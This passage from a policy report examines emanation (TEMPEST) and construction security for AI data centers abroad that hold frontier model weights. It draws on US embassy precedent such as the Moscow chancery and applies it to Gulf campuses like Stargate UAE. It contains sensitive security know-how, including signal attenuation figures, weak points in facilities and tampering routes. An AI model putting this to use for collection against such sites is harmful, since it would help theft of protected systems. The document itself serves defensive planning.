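The State Department followed the same principle. The U.S. Department of State's *12 FAM 630* (2000), a chapter of its internal rulebook, required countermeasures in the highest threat environments even for unclassified information, in proportion to the risk. An older chapter, the U.S. Department of State's *12 FAM 610*, applied its computer security rules to other agencies' unclassified work in controlled-access areas at posts with a "critical" technical threat. This is plausibly because a hostile host government can listen all the time and could learn a good deal about a mission's staff and plans from routine records.

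Commercial model weights have no classification label, so under a literal reading of the 1993 instruction they would count as unclassified. They would get a review and the strongest protection in a high-threat environment, but no countermeasures in a medium-threat one. That drop is reasonable for visa appointments but too sharp for weights worth billions of dollars.

A company could instead treat its frontier weights as the equivalent of Top Secret information, much as RAND does at SL5. The weights would need a review in high-threat and low-threat environments, and presumably in medium-threat ones. The country's rating would still affect how much protection the site needed, but a low threat rating would no longer be a reason to skip the review.

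### What is public about the current instruction

CNSSI 7000, the successor to the 1993 instruction, is classified Confidential, although its title is not, according to the reference list in the U.S. Air Force's 2007 instruction. CSIAC still listed it as current policy in November 2025. CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* has no entry for it between January 2024 and April 2026, but records new versions of several other documents from the same committee. The Defense Department checklist on STIG Viewer mentions amendments to CNSSI 7000, but they do not appear to be public.

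The public also cannot confirm that CNSSI 7000 keeps the three threat environments or the same triggers for a review. Two documents provide some evidence that the government still assesses the TEMPEST threat centrally. Under the Air Force's 2007 instruction, the CTTA passes on the national committee's guidance about technical threats at home and abroad. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's 2021 construction standard for SCIFs, the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, tells CTTAs to consult an NSA list of technical threats. Neither document gives the number of rating levels.

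At least one part of the instruction became less secret. The definition of "special category" information, which includes sensitive compartmented information, was Confidential in 1993. By 2007, the Air Force described the definition in CNSSI 7000 as unclassified but for official use only.

### Planning around a secret rating

A company can't look up a country's rating, and even one with cleared staff would find it hard to use. According to NCSC, linking a threat level to the country or city of a SCIF normally creates information classified at the same level as the threat list. If a similar rule applied to AI campuses, a company that learned the rating couldn't put it in an ordinary site-selection memo or explain it to an uncleared architect. Annex A is also closed to foreign nationals, so the company couldn't share it with a local partner or many of its own engineers.

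New Zealand, a US ally, keeps similar information secret. Its signals intelligence agency, GCSB, applies its emanation threat assessments to New Zealand's agencies abroad and to secure sites at home. Only authorized people can see GCSB's confidential document on TEMPEST threats and countermeasures.

The ratings are secret because a published list would offend friendly governments with poor ratings and let hostile ones learn whether the United States had noticed their operations. The government could tell a company what to build without disclosing the rating, but the instructions might reveal it. If it told a company to shield an unclassified data hall in one country but not in another, anyone who saw both buildings could guess which country had the worse rating.

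Without the official rating, a company can make its own estimate from the same three factors. Court cases and press reports may show whether a host government has spied on foreign companies, and trade and defense ties indicate what it would lose if caught. The government's ability to collect emanations is much harder to judge from public sources, so the NSA's assessment would help most there.

### Friendly hosts and foreign embassies

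A friendly government may have the means and a motive to collect intelligence. NSTISSC's 1995 list of countries includes US allies. France, Germany, Israel, Japan and the Netherlands are among the names that the transcriber recovered and did not mark as doubtful.

An ally may be on the list only because it could intercept emanations, not because it had spied on the United States that way. The covering memorandum describes all the listed countries as known to exploit emanations, but the legible introduction to the list refers to countries with the capability, and a footnote marks only some as "known to have" done something whose description the NSA redacted. The markings are illegible, so they don't show whether any ally is among those countries. Even so, reviewers evidently could not assume that an alliance ruled out a TEMPEST threat. The same caution would apply to the Gulf states, which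 are US partners but not treaty allies.

The main threat may come from a third country's intelligence service rather than the host's. Some governments let foreign intelligence services operate in their capitals as long as they leave local targets alone. In such a city, a third country could collect from an American site with little risk, even if the host had no interest in the site. The 1993 definition of a high environment contains the phrase "that would otherwise be characterized", which may mean that some factor can raise a place from a lower rating. A listed country's activity there could be one such factor, since the 1995 amendments changed that definition too.

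NCSC assesses the threat from foreign embassies partly site by site. It considers it critical to identify the other occupants of the building and of adjacent buildings, and it warns that a site may need more countermeasures where countries with a high or critical technical threat have a diplomatic presence. Assessing the site is more useful than relying on a national rating because embassies cluster in capitals. A signal from a desert campus would be about 50 dB weaker at an embassy 30 kilometers away than at an embassy 100 meters away, before counting any walls.

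A single rating for a whole country can therefore be too high for a remote campus if it reflects the embassies in the capital. It can also be too low, because the host country's security service may be able to operate more freely in a remote area, where few outsiders would notice a new building or a parked truck. The Defense Department checklist lets a regional command assess TEMPEST risk for a whole theater of military operations. That may be practical for units that keep moving, but a campus stays in one place for decades and can have its own assessment.

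### When the rating changes

Governments and alliances can change during the life of a building. The 1993 instruction describes Annex A as an annual assessment, but the March 1995 version replaced one from June 1991 that was last updated in September 1991. The memorandum that came with the new version mentions no updates in between. If there were none, reviewers spent more than three years using ratings that predated the breakup of the Soviet Union.

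A threat assessment can also change suddenly after a building is finished. The Air Force's CTTA can send out urgent changes that units must follow, but the finished building will still be hard to shield. NCSC requires builders to design TEMPEST countermeasures into SCIFs abroad from the start.

An AI company could build for a worse rating than it expects. Suppose shielding part of a hall costs $50 million during construction, or $200 million later, when the company would have to shut down the GPUs. Ignoring interest and any loss before the retrofit, shielding at the start is cheaper on average if the chance of a rating change that would require a retrofit is above 25 percent. Below that, the company might do better to leave space for shielding and buy extra land.

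If relations with the host country deteriorate, a company can also delete its frontier weights from the campus and use the GPUs for less sensitive models, an option that an embassy usually doesn't have. Deletion doesn't protect information that someone has already intercepted, and the company needs enough computing power elsewhere to run the frontier models.

### Ratings made for other purposes

The State Department's Security Environment Threat List looks like the closest substitute. NCSC's *Physical Security*, a web page on its work protecting US missions, describes the list as biannual and notes that intelligence agencies contribute to its ratings for human intelligence and technical threats. The technical ratings apply to cities and range from low to critical. If a city has no rating, SCIF builders use the rating of the nearest rated city in the same country. If only the capital is rated,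 its rating applies to the whole country.

The method is public, but the technical ratings are classified. The ratings also cover more than emanations. For SCIFs abroad that are outside an ambassador's authority, they determine who may work on the building and how carefully the builders must guard their materials. These precautions are mainly against hidden microphones and other planted devices. An intelligence service that is good at planting devices may have little skill at intercepting faint radio signals, which is presumably why NCSC has CTTAs consult the NSA's list as well.

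The State Department has published separate ratings for crime and terrorism in many cities. These ratings are poor evidence about espionage, because a city with little crime and a strong police force may also have a very capable security service.

The FBI's National Security Threat List was also made for a different purpose. The 1999–2000 edition, which the FBI's director sent to Congress, named Sudan, Syria and Vietnam but not France, Germany, Israel or Japan. China and Taiwan appear on both it and the 1995 TEMPEST list. Some of the differences may reflect events in the several years between the two lists. Still, a company that relied on the FBI's list would have missed several countries that NSTISSC considered capable of TEMPEST collection.

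Export rules are even less relevant to TEMPEST threat. The Commerce Department's abandoned January 2025 rule sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan were all in the most trusted tier, and all five names are legible on the 1995 TEMPEST list. The tiers reflected how far the US government trusted each country to keep chips and models out of the wrong hands, which is little indication of whether the country's own intelligence service would eavesdrop on an American data center.

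A company can still use poor public ratings to rule out a country. Good ratings are much weaker evidence of a low threat, because a trusted government may have a capable intelligence service and may let other countries' services work in its capital.

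## US embassy construction in high-threat countries as a precedent

A company can avoid countries with a poor threat rating, but the State Department needs embassies even in hostile capitals. It has therefore had to work out how to build rooms for secret work on territory that another state controls. Its precautions include TEMPEST shielding, but most are meant to protect against planted devices. Those precautions also matter for TEMPEST, because a receiver planted beside a server rack would pick up a much stronger signal than one at the perimeter fence.

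### Site and construction plan

The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* sets the site rules for new embassies. Where the threat rating is high enough, a new embassy must bring nearly all US government staff in the city onto one site. The building must also withstand a bomb as well as would be required of a building set back at least 100 feet from the property line. Until December 2022, the law required the 100-foot setback itself.

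A hundred feet is about 30 meters, which puts a building in facility Zone B, but signals weaken by about 10 dB less over that distance than over 100 meters. An embassy that now meets the blast standard with stronger walls may have less than 100 feet of ground around it, so it can comply with the law and still have a TEMPEST problem.

Finding land is slow even for a government. In Tunis, State Department offices took nearly four years to agree on a site that met both security and communications needs, according to GAO's *Management Weaknesses in the Security Construction Program* (1991). In Abu Dhabi, the department asked for a larger plot in 1986 because its security standards had changed, according to GAO's *Status of the Diplomatic Security Construction Program* (1991). The host government offered one the next year on condition that it got a diplomatic site in Washington, and an AI company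 has nothing comparable to offer.

Each project then needs a construction security plan. Under the State Department's *Construction Security Certification Program* (2002), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual, the plan covers the work, the labor schedule, the purchase of materials, and the handling of documents and staff. Before construction starts on a building for classified work, the Secretary of State must certify to two congressional committees that the project and the finished building will be secure. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to consult the Director of National Intelligence first, and the Director must put any disagreement in writing. This check is useful because the department that wants the building also certifies it.

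### Workers and materials

Only American companies and majority-American joint ventures can win embassy contracts that are worth more than $25 million or involve more than low-level technical security, if at least three qualified bidders compete. US citizens must hold at least 65 percent of the supervisory jobs on site. The law makes an exception for countries that prohibit American contractors. Builders can see the blueprints only under special security procedures. The State Department's *Industrial Security Division Overview* (2023) describes the office that oversees how contractors protect such information.

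Local crews can still do much of the ordinary work. Cleared Americans build the areas where staff will handle classified information, and cleared surveillance technicians watch the other workers. When GAO visited Nicosia, there was one technician for every seven workers on finishing work in sensitive areas. In Georgetown, Guyana, there was sometimes one for every 35 foreign workers, which seems too many for one person to watch closely. The department had no standard for the ratio at the time. A 2024 contract notice, *Construction Security Monitoring Services*, shows that the department still uses this kind of monitoring at selected posts.

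The State Department's *Construction Security, Construction Materials, and Transit Security* (1994) divides construction materials into those that staff can inspect on arrival and those they can't. Uninspectable materials meant for a controlled area must travel under the continuous control of cleared US citizens or in a container with approved tamper sensors. If an escort loses sight of the shipment, or a sensor indicates tampering, the shipment counts as compromised, and builders may use its uninspectable items only in other parts of the embassy.

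The department also tries to keep sellers and shippers from learning which goods are worth tampering with. Any message that links materials to a controlled area is classified Confidential. In Pretoria, the contractor was supposed to buy materials for the most sensitive areas in a single cash purchase and take them away immediately. Instead, it took deliveries in stages and sent some of the materials by South African railways without an approved shipping plan.

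### Shielding and inspection

In 1986 the State Department planned to shield most of each new embassy. It did so in only two projects. In 1988, because of the cost, it switched to shielding just an inner core or a conference room. Redesigning the Santiago embassy this way saved more than $3 million.

Inspectors visit at least twice. The first visit normally comes when construction begins and includes a baseline search for devices. If possible, a second team comes once the building has its outside walls and windows, while faults are still fairly easy to reach. The final inspection, before the contractor leaves, covers shielded enclosures, grounding, alarms and the project's security records. Staff can move in before minor faults are fixed if the inspectors find nothing that should prevent it.

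The host country can stop this last step without entering the embassy. In Sanaa, after years of precautions at the embassy, Yemeni customs officials seized the inspectors' equipment, and the State Department canceled the inspection.

### What the precautions cost

GAO put a price on several precautions that the department added after it had made its original estimates:

| Precaution | Embassy | Added cost |
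|---|---|---|
| Cleared American workers in classified areas | Sanaa | Nearly $2 million |
| Stricter site and perimeter security | Sanaa | Over $1 million |
| Secure storage and shipment | Sanaa and Amman together | More than $1 million |
| Metal liner against electronic eavesdropping | Pretoria | About $1 million |

The Sanaa embassy cost $37.6 million in total, so the cleared workers added about 5 percent. The Pretoria liner was about 2 percent of that project's estimated cost. Both shares are much smaller than the one in an internal State Department analysis from 1988, which found that security of all kinds accounted for more than half of building costs. That share presumably includes blast protection and all the other security features in the original designs.

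Five years after Congress authorized the program, the department had completed only 7 of 57 planned projects. GAO blamed changing security rules, but also unfilled jobs, poor planning and weak contractors, so the record doesn't show how much of the delay the security measures alone caused.

### The Moscow chancery

The US embassy office building in Moscow is the best-known case of what happens without these controls. In 1969 the two governments agreed to exchange embassy sites, and the United States received an 85-year lease on 10 acres. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the two sides signed construction terms in 1972 under which Soviet builders would supply the foundation and frame, using Soviet materials. The Americans would have full control only over finishing the interiors of the top four floors.

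In *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*, Representative Hyde (1990) lists the State Department's reasons for accepting Soviet labor. Using American workers in Moscow would have meant accepting Soviet workers in Washington, Soviet labor might be cheaper, and the Soviets had built all the other foreign embassies in the city. A company planning a data center campus abroad could easily make the last two arguments for using local labor.

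Two American firms designed the building, but the Soviet contractor did the detailed structural design. According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Report to Congress on the Structural Assessment of the New U.S. Embassy* (1987), every structural element and material except the outer facing brick was Soviet-made. One-story column sections, precast floor planks and wall panels arrived at the site, where crews fastened them together. The contract limited the State Department to nine supervisors there, and sometimes only five were present. No number of supervisors on the site could have seen what went into a column at the factory. James Schlesinger, who led an investigation of the project, told the Senate that off-site casting had given the Soviets "too much opportunity, too much temptation".

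Hyde reports that a KGB defector, Victor Sheymov, warned the United States of the plan to bug the structure in 1980, six months after work on the foundation began. The frame was not complete until June 1982, so stopping at once would have meant abandoning little more than a foundation. The United States did not lock out the Soviet workers until August 1985. Hyde was a critic writing with hindsight, and he concedes that people disputed who was responsible for the delay. One explanation he gives is that US intelligence agencies were confident they could find and remove any devices.

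The United States could not remove all the devices from its embassy, at least not at a reasonable cost. Investigators found devices inside structural parts, and engineers began to worry that further digging would weaken the building. The legal half of the definition of inspectable space doesn't account for this problem. The United States had every right to remove an interceptor from its own embassy, but that right was of little use when the interceptor was inside a load-bearing column.

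The ordinary construction faults, by contrast, were cheap to fix. The National Bureau of Standards estimated the structural repairs at about $1.5 million at Washington prices. For the security problem, Hyde (1990), in *Embassy Moscow*, gives these estimates:

| Remedy | Estimated cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million | Devices would remain below |
| Replace the top five floors | $225 million | Devices would remain below |
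| Demolish to the foundation and rebuild | $270 million | Wasteful, and the foundation might not be safe |
| Finish the building for unclassified work and add a secure annex | $320 million to $350 million | Needed more land and years of further negotiation |

The State Department preferred to demolish and rebuild. GAO's *Alternatives for Reconstruction and Their Costs* (1990) found that security-related items made up most of the $270 million. A congressman had told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the preliminary estimate for making the building secure was about $90 million. Congress could not agree on any of the options, and building with American workers also required a new agreement with Moscow.

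In December 1991 the head of the Soviet security service gave the US ambassador the bugging plans and some of the instruments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Americans could not prove that the plans were complete. In June 1992 Russia agreed to let them build with their own workers, materials and design. Contractors with Top Secret clearances removed everything above the sixth-floor slab, then added four floors and a penthouse. Demolition started in January 1997, and staff could move in from May 5, 2000.

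Congress appropriated $240 million for this work. By March 1987 it had already provided $192 million for the whole embassy complex, originally estimated at $75 million to $100 million, according to GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987). The United States billed the Soviet Union $29 million in 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bills Soviets for $29 Million on Embassy Building* reports, and considered a further claim for the bugging. Damages of about that size would have covered only a small part of the cost of the replacement.

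Nearly 15 years passed between the lockout and the new opening date, but the rebuilding took less than three and a half. Studies, negotiation and disagreement over money took up most of the rest. An AI company would not need an act of Congress, but it probably could not wait even three years, because much of its hardware would be out of date by then.

The design that the government finally built put trusted floors on top of an untrusted structure, so it was closer to the partial replacements than to the full demolition the State Department had wanted. The 1972 agreement had also reserved the top floors for American finishing work, but the columns and floor planks on those floors were Soviet. A protected core needs trusted materials throughout its structure as well as in its interior.

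### Where an AI campus differs

An embassy has legal protections that a company lacks. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, the host country's officials may not enter or search an embassy without the consent of the head of the mission. They also may not open or detain a diplomatic bag, which can carry official documents and equipment. A private data center is subject to the host country's search warrants, safety inspections and customs officers, unless another agreement exempts it.

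Inviolability provides limited protection against eavesdropping. It keeps the host's officials out of the building but gives the embassy no right to search the apartment across the street. In Moscow, it did not protect against the bugged columns because the United States had agreed to accept them. For TEMPEST purposes, a company might gain more from a right to inspect the land around its campus, with access in less than an hour, than from a promise that the police will stay outside the fence.

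The difference in scale between embassies and data centers matters more. A campus with 500 megawatts of computing equipment, in racks that each use 120 kilowatts and hold 72 GPUs, would have about 4,200 racks and 300,000 GPUs. The State Department gave up on shielding whole office buildings because of the cost, and the campus would also have to remove 500 megawatts of heat, far more than an office building produces.

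Supervising the construction workers is also a problem. If 5,000 people were building the campus, the company would need more than 700 cleared technicians to watch them at the Nicosia ratio. If only 300 of the workers ever entered the most sensitive rooms, 43 technicians would be enough, but the company would have to keep everyone else out of those rooms for the entire project.

A campus keeps receiving new hardware after it is built, while a finished embassy changes slowly. If 2 percent of the 300,000 GPUs failed each year, staff would install about 16 replacements a day. Nobody can fully inspect a GPU on arrival, so each one would need an escort or a sealed container under the embassy rules. Repairs are also a risk, because a campus may depend on visiting technicians from dozens of suppliers. At US missions abroad, the U.S. Code provides for cleared personnel to keep maintenance and repair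 secure.

Finally, one government is responsible for an embassy, while a data center campus may involve a landowner, a developer, a power company, a cloud operator and an AI company, each with its own contractors. Even the State Department had trouble dividing responsibility for construction security between two of its own offices. Its building office believed the split had slowed design and certification, and took over that responsibility in 1990. The AI company would need one person with the authority to stop work on the whole site, much like the site security manager on an embassy project. Every contract would have to recognize that authority, including those the AI company didn't sign.

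### What a company can copy

A small protected core is the most useful part of the precedent. At an AI campus, the core would hold the key servers and administrators' consoles, which are the cheapest equipment to shield, and perhaps the servers that store complete copies of the weights. Trusted crews could build it with materials the company bought and shipped itself.

The core would not protect weights while the GPUs are using them. Stealing a large model through the air would still be very hard, but a receiver inside a wall or a cooling unit could draw power from the building and record for years. The company should therefore apply some of its controls on materials to the halls too, starting with whatever will be closest to the racks.

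Data center builders often order power and cooling equipment as large factory-made modules because assembling them on site takes longer. This repeats the arrangement that failed in Moscow, since much of the work happens where the customer can't see it. The customer could station inspectors at the factory or take apart a few modules chosen at random. Random checks are weaker than continuous control, but they make tampering with any module risky because the supplier doesn't know which ones will be opened.

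The State Department's rule for compromised shipments would transfer easily to AI data centers. If a pallet of GPUs spent a night unattended at an airport, the company could still install the GPUs in a hall that runs only public models, away from its frontier weights.

Inspection before use may be easier for a company than for an embassy. An embassy is no use while it stands empty, but a new data hall can run public models while inspectors search it and measure its emanations. The company would load its own weights only after the hall had passed. Waiting would take some discipline, because the company will have bought the GPUs to train its newest models. The embassy rules make approval a condition of occupancy, and a company could write the same condition into its own procedures before construction starts.

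Requiring American labor for a whole data center campus would be much harder. Few companies could bring in thousands of cleared workers, and the host country may insist on local jobs. The 100-foot setback is also of little use as a model, because a campus outside a city can usually get far more land than an embassy in the middle of one.

### What a treaty or data embassy could add

A data embassy is a data center in one country that holds another country's data under something like diplomatic protection. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first data embassy agreement in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases on servers in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the server space without Estonia's consent. The two governments needed a separate agreement because the Vienna Convention protects the premises of a diplomatic mission, and a room of backup servers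 doesn't clearly qualify as mission premises.

An AI campus would extend the idea considerably. Estonia's servers hold a state's own data in a small space, while a campus would hold a private company's models and its customers' data in several very large buildings. The host might reasonably object to a huge site that its police, tax officials and fire inspectors could not enter. Immunity for the protected core alone would be easier to negotiate, particularly if the US government leased the room or took formal custody of its contents.

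The agreement could address problems that arose with the embassies. The host could agree that its customs officers will not open sealed hardware or seize test equipment, which would prevent a repeat of what happened in Sanaa. It could also accept American workers and materials for the core, and let campus guards search nearby land together with local police. An AI company and its government would have the most leverage before the GPUs ship. According to Hyde, the United States lost much of its leverage in Moscow when it let Soviet diplomats move into their new housing in Washington before its own building had made progress.

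A treaty can't stop someone from listening outside the fence, though it can make getting caught more damaging diplomatically. The host country would also keep control of the power supply. An embassy can run on generators for a while, but replacing 500 megawatts for a campus of this size would be difficult, and the host government could threaten a blackout to demand access.

The agreement should also say what happens if relations break down. The Vienna Convention requires a host to respect and protect an embassy's premises even after the two countries cut ties or go to war. A company could ask for similar protection while it removes its equipment, but it would be unwise to depend on it, because shipping out 4,200 racks would take months. If the stored weights are encrypted, staff can instead shut down the GPUs and destroy the keys in minutes.

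## AI campuses in the Gulf states

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest outside the United States. Its builders face the same problem as embassy builders, but on a much larger scale and, as far as the public record shows, without diplomatic immunity. The site is also within range of Iranian missiles and drones, and the UAE is changing the design to withstand them. These changes will affect how far the campus's signals travel.

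### Who owns and runs the sites

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile (26-square-kilometer) campus with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it and will operate it with several US companies. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. G42 is therefore closely connected to the host country's security services.

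The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster that OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle are due to operate. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as expected on October 26.

In Saudi Arabia the main company is Humain, backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported in September that Humain says its plans are on schedule despite the war. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* describes several American projects in the two countries, all still under construction in spring 2026.

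| Project | Lead company | Planned size | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | G42 | 5 GW | First phase under construction, later phases under revision |
| Stargate UAE, the first phase of that campus | G42, with OpenAI and Oracle | 1 GW | First 200 MW expected in 2026 |
| Microsoft's AI infrastructure in the UAE | Microsoft | $15.2 billion | Under construction in spring 2026 |
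| Humain's data centers in Saudi Arabia | Humain | More than 6 GW | Raising an initial $2.5 billion in September 2026 |
| xAI's data center in Saudi Arabia | xAI, with Humain | 500 MW | Under construction in spring 2026 |

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At 120 kilowatts per rack of 72 GPUs, 35,000 chips would use about 60 megawatts, or 120 megawatts if each GB300 counts as two GPUs. That is only 1 to 2 percent of the 5 gigawatts planned in Abu Dhabi. The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (2026) reports that the most advanced US chips are now arriving in the Gulf.

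The partners do not appear to have said publicly whether the campus will hold frontier weights, but their plans suggest that it will. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. Those models could run elsewhere, but the Commerce Department promotes the campus for its fast responses to users within 3,200 kilometers, and that advantage depends on having copies of the models on site.

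There is also no clear public account of who guards the campus. G42's own guards, the Emirati police and the armed forces could all be involved, and an American company's freedom to search would depend on which of them were.

### The Iranian attacks and the redesign

After US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in early 2026, Iran began firing at Gulf countries that host American forces. On March 1, its drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the attacks damaged the structures and cut off power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

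Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported US military and intelligence operations. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) likewise blames Washington for giving these buildings both military and civilian uses. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video with a map of its supposed location. The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. Iran could have found the location from satellite images or from anyone working on the project, so the video doesn't show that Iran has been collecting signals there.

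By September, the UAE was revising the plan. Four of Reuters' sources said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. Other likely changes were blast-resistant concrete, air defenses, and backup power and cooling. The first phase would go ahead near the air base with some added protection.

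G42 said work was progressing as planned and the project's details were under continuous review. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan, so anything beyond the first phase may still change.

### Reviewing the Abu Dhabi site from public evidence

A countermeasure review of Stargate UAE would start with the size of the site. If the original campus were a square, each side would be about 5.1 kilometers, and a hall at the center would be about 2.5 kilometers from the fence. A signal from that hall would be 28 dB weaker at the fence than at 100 meters. A patrol car could cross the campus in less than ten minutes.

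Under the Air Force manual's one-hour rule for foreign bases, the AI company could count that land as inspectable space only if its staff could get onto it at less than an hour's notice. No public document gives OpenAI or Oracle such a right in Abu Dhabi. Several American companies will share the campus, and the Commerce Department's plan also includes a science park. If the park has its own tenants and locked laboratories, it could leave a large gap in the inspectable space.

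A stranger would find little cover in the desert outside the fence. Al Dhafra air base could offer more, because the Emirati armed forces control it and an American company would not expect to search it. American troops there may discourage Chinese or Iranian collectors, but they also make the area more attractive to any service that wants to collect military signals. The base has also long hosted aircraft from France, which is on NSTISSC's 1995 list of countries with a TEMPEST capability. A reviewer would need to know how far the French buildings are from the halls. The embassies in Abu Dhabi city are probably too far away to matter much for radiated signals.

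#### The host's own services

Joint searches with Emirati forces could help against a third country's receiver, but they offer almost no protection against the UAE itself. Emirati intelligence services could place a receiver on the campus and control who looked for it. They could also use easier methods, such as putting an agent among the maintenance staff.

The UAE has shown that it can hire foreign expertise. In 2021, three former US intelligence and military personnel reached an agreement with the US Justice Department to resolve charges over their work for an Emirati company that hacked computers for the UAE government. The case is good evidence of ambition and skill in hacking, but little evidence of whether the UAE can collect emanations.

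The UAE's technical ability to spy on its guests may matter less than what it would lose if caught. It needs many more American chips to fill 5 gigawatts, and Washington could stop the deliveries. That threat is strongest while most of the chips are undelivered. If the United States approved all 5 gigawatts at once, the UAE would have less to lose by spying. Approving the chips in stages therefore has some security value, even if the licenses contain no TEMPEST terms.

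#### Chinese, Russian and Iranian activity

China's presence is the best documented of the three. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have data centers or supply telecom networks in the Gulf, and that much of this infrastructure is still operating. Telecom equipment is a particular concern because it sits where copper lines enter a site, and technicians have an ordinary reason to visit it.

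G42 had its own links to China. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, according to Beacon Global Strategies' *Building Data Centers in the Middle East*. Removing it lowers the chance of a compromised device inside G42's halls but doesn't affect equipment in the telephone company's room or at a neighboring business. The Washington Institute argues that outsiders should be able to verify G42's separation from China because diplomatic assurances aren't enough.

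Evidence about Russia is weaker. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that, according to a leaked US intelligence document, Russian intelligence officers had claimed that Emirati security officials agreed to work with them against US and British agencies. The UAE called this false, and the officers may have been exaggerating to impress their superiors. Iran has a clear interest in the site, but its public actions have been threats and attacks rather than spying. Knowing which data halls are running would help Iran choose targets, and it could learn this from the timing of power use, even if the timing revealed nothing about the AI models.

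This evidence is too thin to support a high, medium or low rating. It does show which facts a reviewer should ask for:

| Missing fact | Answer that would lower the concern | Answer that would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to land near the halls | American staff can search any of it within an hour, without saying where in advance | They need permission from G42 or the police, or can't enter some areas |
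| Occupants inside the fence | Known tenants, far from the halls | A science park or contractors' offices with changing occupants |
| Telecom and power rooms | The AI company can inspect them, and outgoing data lines are fiber | An outside supplier locks them, and copper lines run past the racks |
| Future chip deliveries | Most still need US approval | The UAE already has all the chips it wants |
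| Signals at the boundary | Tests find no match with the company's own job logs | Tests find a match that persists over time |

The last row can outweigh much of the rest. If a capable team finds nothing useful at the fence, who the neighbors are matters less for radiated signals, though it still matters for signals carried along pipes and cables.

### What dispersal does to the boundary

Splitting the campus weakens emanation security only a little if each new site gets a fair share of the land. Suppose the UAE divides the original 26 square kilometers into five equal squares. A hall at the center of each would be about 1.1 kilometers from the fence instead of 2.5, which reduces the signal's attenuation at the fence by only 7 dB. The total fence length would grow from about 20 kilometers to 46, so the same number of guards would have to watch more than twice as much boundary.

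The buffers could shrink much more if the new sites went into industrial areas or existing compounds. A hall with only 100 meters of controlled ground would have 28 dB less attenuation from distance than the center of the original campus. It would also lose most of the protection that long runs of controlled ground give to pipes and copper lines. A reviewer would have to investigate the neighbors of each site.

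The GPUs would also mask one another's signals less. Splitting them evenly among five buildings instead of one would reduce the masking from unrelated signals by 7 dB. This matters little if each building still holds tens of thousands of GPUs.

More sites also mean more of the equipment that is easiest to attack. Connecting five sites directly to one another takes ten links and 20 encryptors, one at each end of every link. Connecting them in a ring would take only ten encryptors. Each site would also need administrators' consoles and key servers, unless the company ran everything from one protected control room. If the links are fiber, the weak points are the rooms at their ends.

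If the sites serve the same model, each needs a complete copy of the weights. A company that wanted to spread out its sites without making several copies could keep the frontier model at the best-protected site and use the others for less sensitive work. But that site would then be a more valuable target for Iran, which is what dispersal was meant to avoid.

### Burial and thick concrete

Underground halls and blast-resistant walls should weaken radiated signals considerably. The Air Force manual counts an 8-inch wall of reinforced concrete as 12 dB of attenuation. If the loss grew in proportion to thickness, a meter of the same concrete would provide about 59 dB, more than the manual's 50 dB standard for a shielded room. The real figure would probably be lower, because some of the loss occurs at the surface and doesn't increase with thickness.

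Earth is less predictable as shielding. Radio waves pass fairly easily through dry sand, so geologists can use radar to look beneath deserts. Wet or salty soil, which is common along Abu Dhabi's coast, blocks them much better. A reviewer should measure how much signals weaken at the finished hall instead of assuming a standard reduction for several meters of ground.

The openings will usually set the limit. If 1 percent of the radiated power escapes through tunnels and vents, the hall as a whole provides no more than 20 dB, however thick its walls are. A large access tunnel can also guide radio waves. For a rectangular metal-walled passage, the lowest frequency that travels freely is:

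f = c / 2w

Here c is the speed of light and w is the width of the passage. A passage 4 meters wide carries frequencies above about 37 megahertz, which includes nearly all the signals of interest from a GPU. Concrete and rock absorb more than metal does, so a real tunnel would weaken the signal along its length, but a few bends and a well-sealed steel door would weaken it much more.

Blast doors can also block radio signals if the builder adds conductive seals around the edges and treats the frames as part of a shield. Ordinary blast doors don't need a continuous electrical connection to their frames, so a door that stops a pressure wave may still leak signals at a gigahertz. Adding the seals is much easier before the doors are ordered, so the UAE's redesign is a good opportunity to include them.

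Conducted emanations remain a problem underground, because a 500-megawatt facility has to bring its power down from the surface and send almost all its heat back up, mostly through pipes. It may have fewer entry points than a surface building, which makes filtering easier, but each one carries more power or heat. Listening devices can also be hidden in thick concrete, as the State Department learned at its Moscow embassy, so the company would need to control the materials and crews for at least the rooms that hold keys and stored weights.

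Other parts of the redesign also help in some ways and cause trouble in others:

| Protection against attack | How it can help against eavesdropping | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors and drone detection | Crews may spot a drone that carries a receiver | Host-country soldiers may occupy compounds that company staff can't enter |
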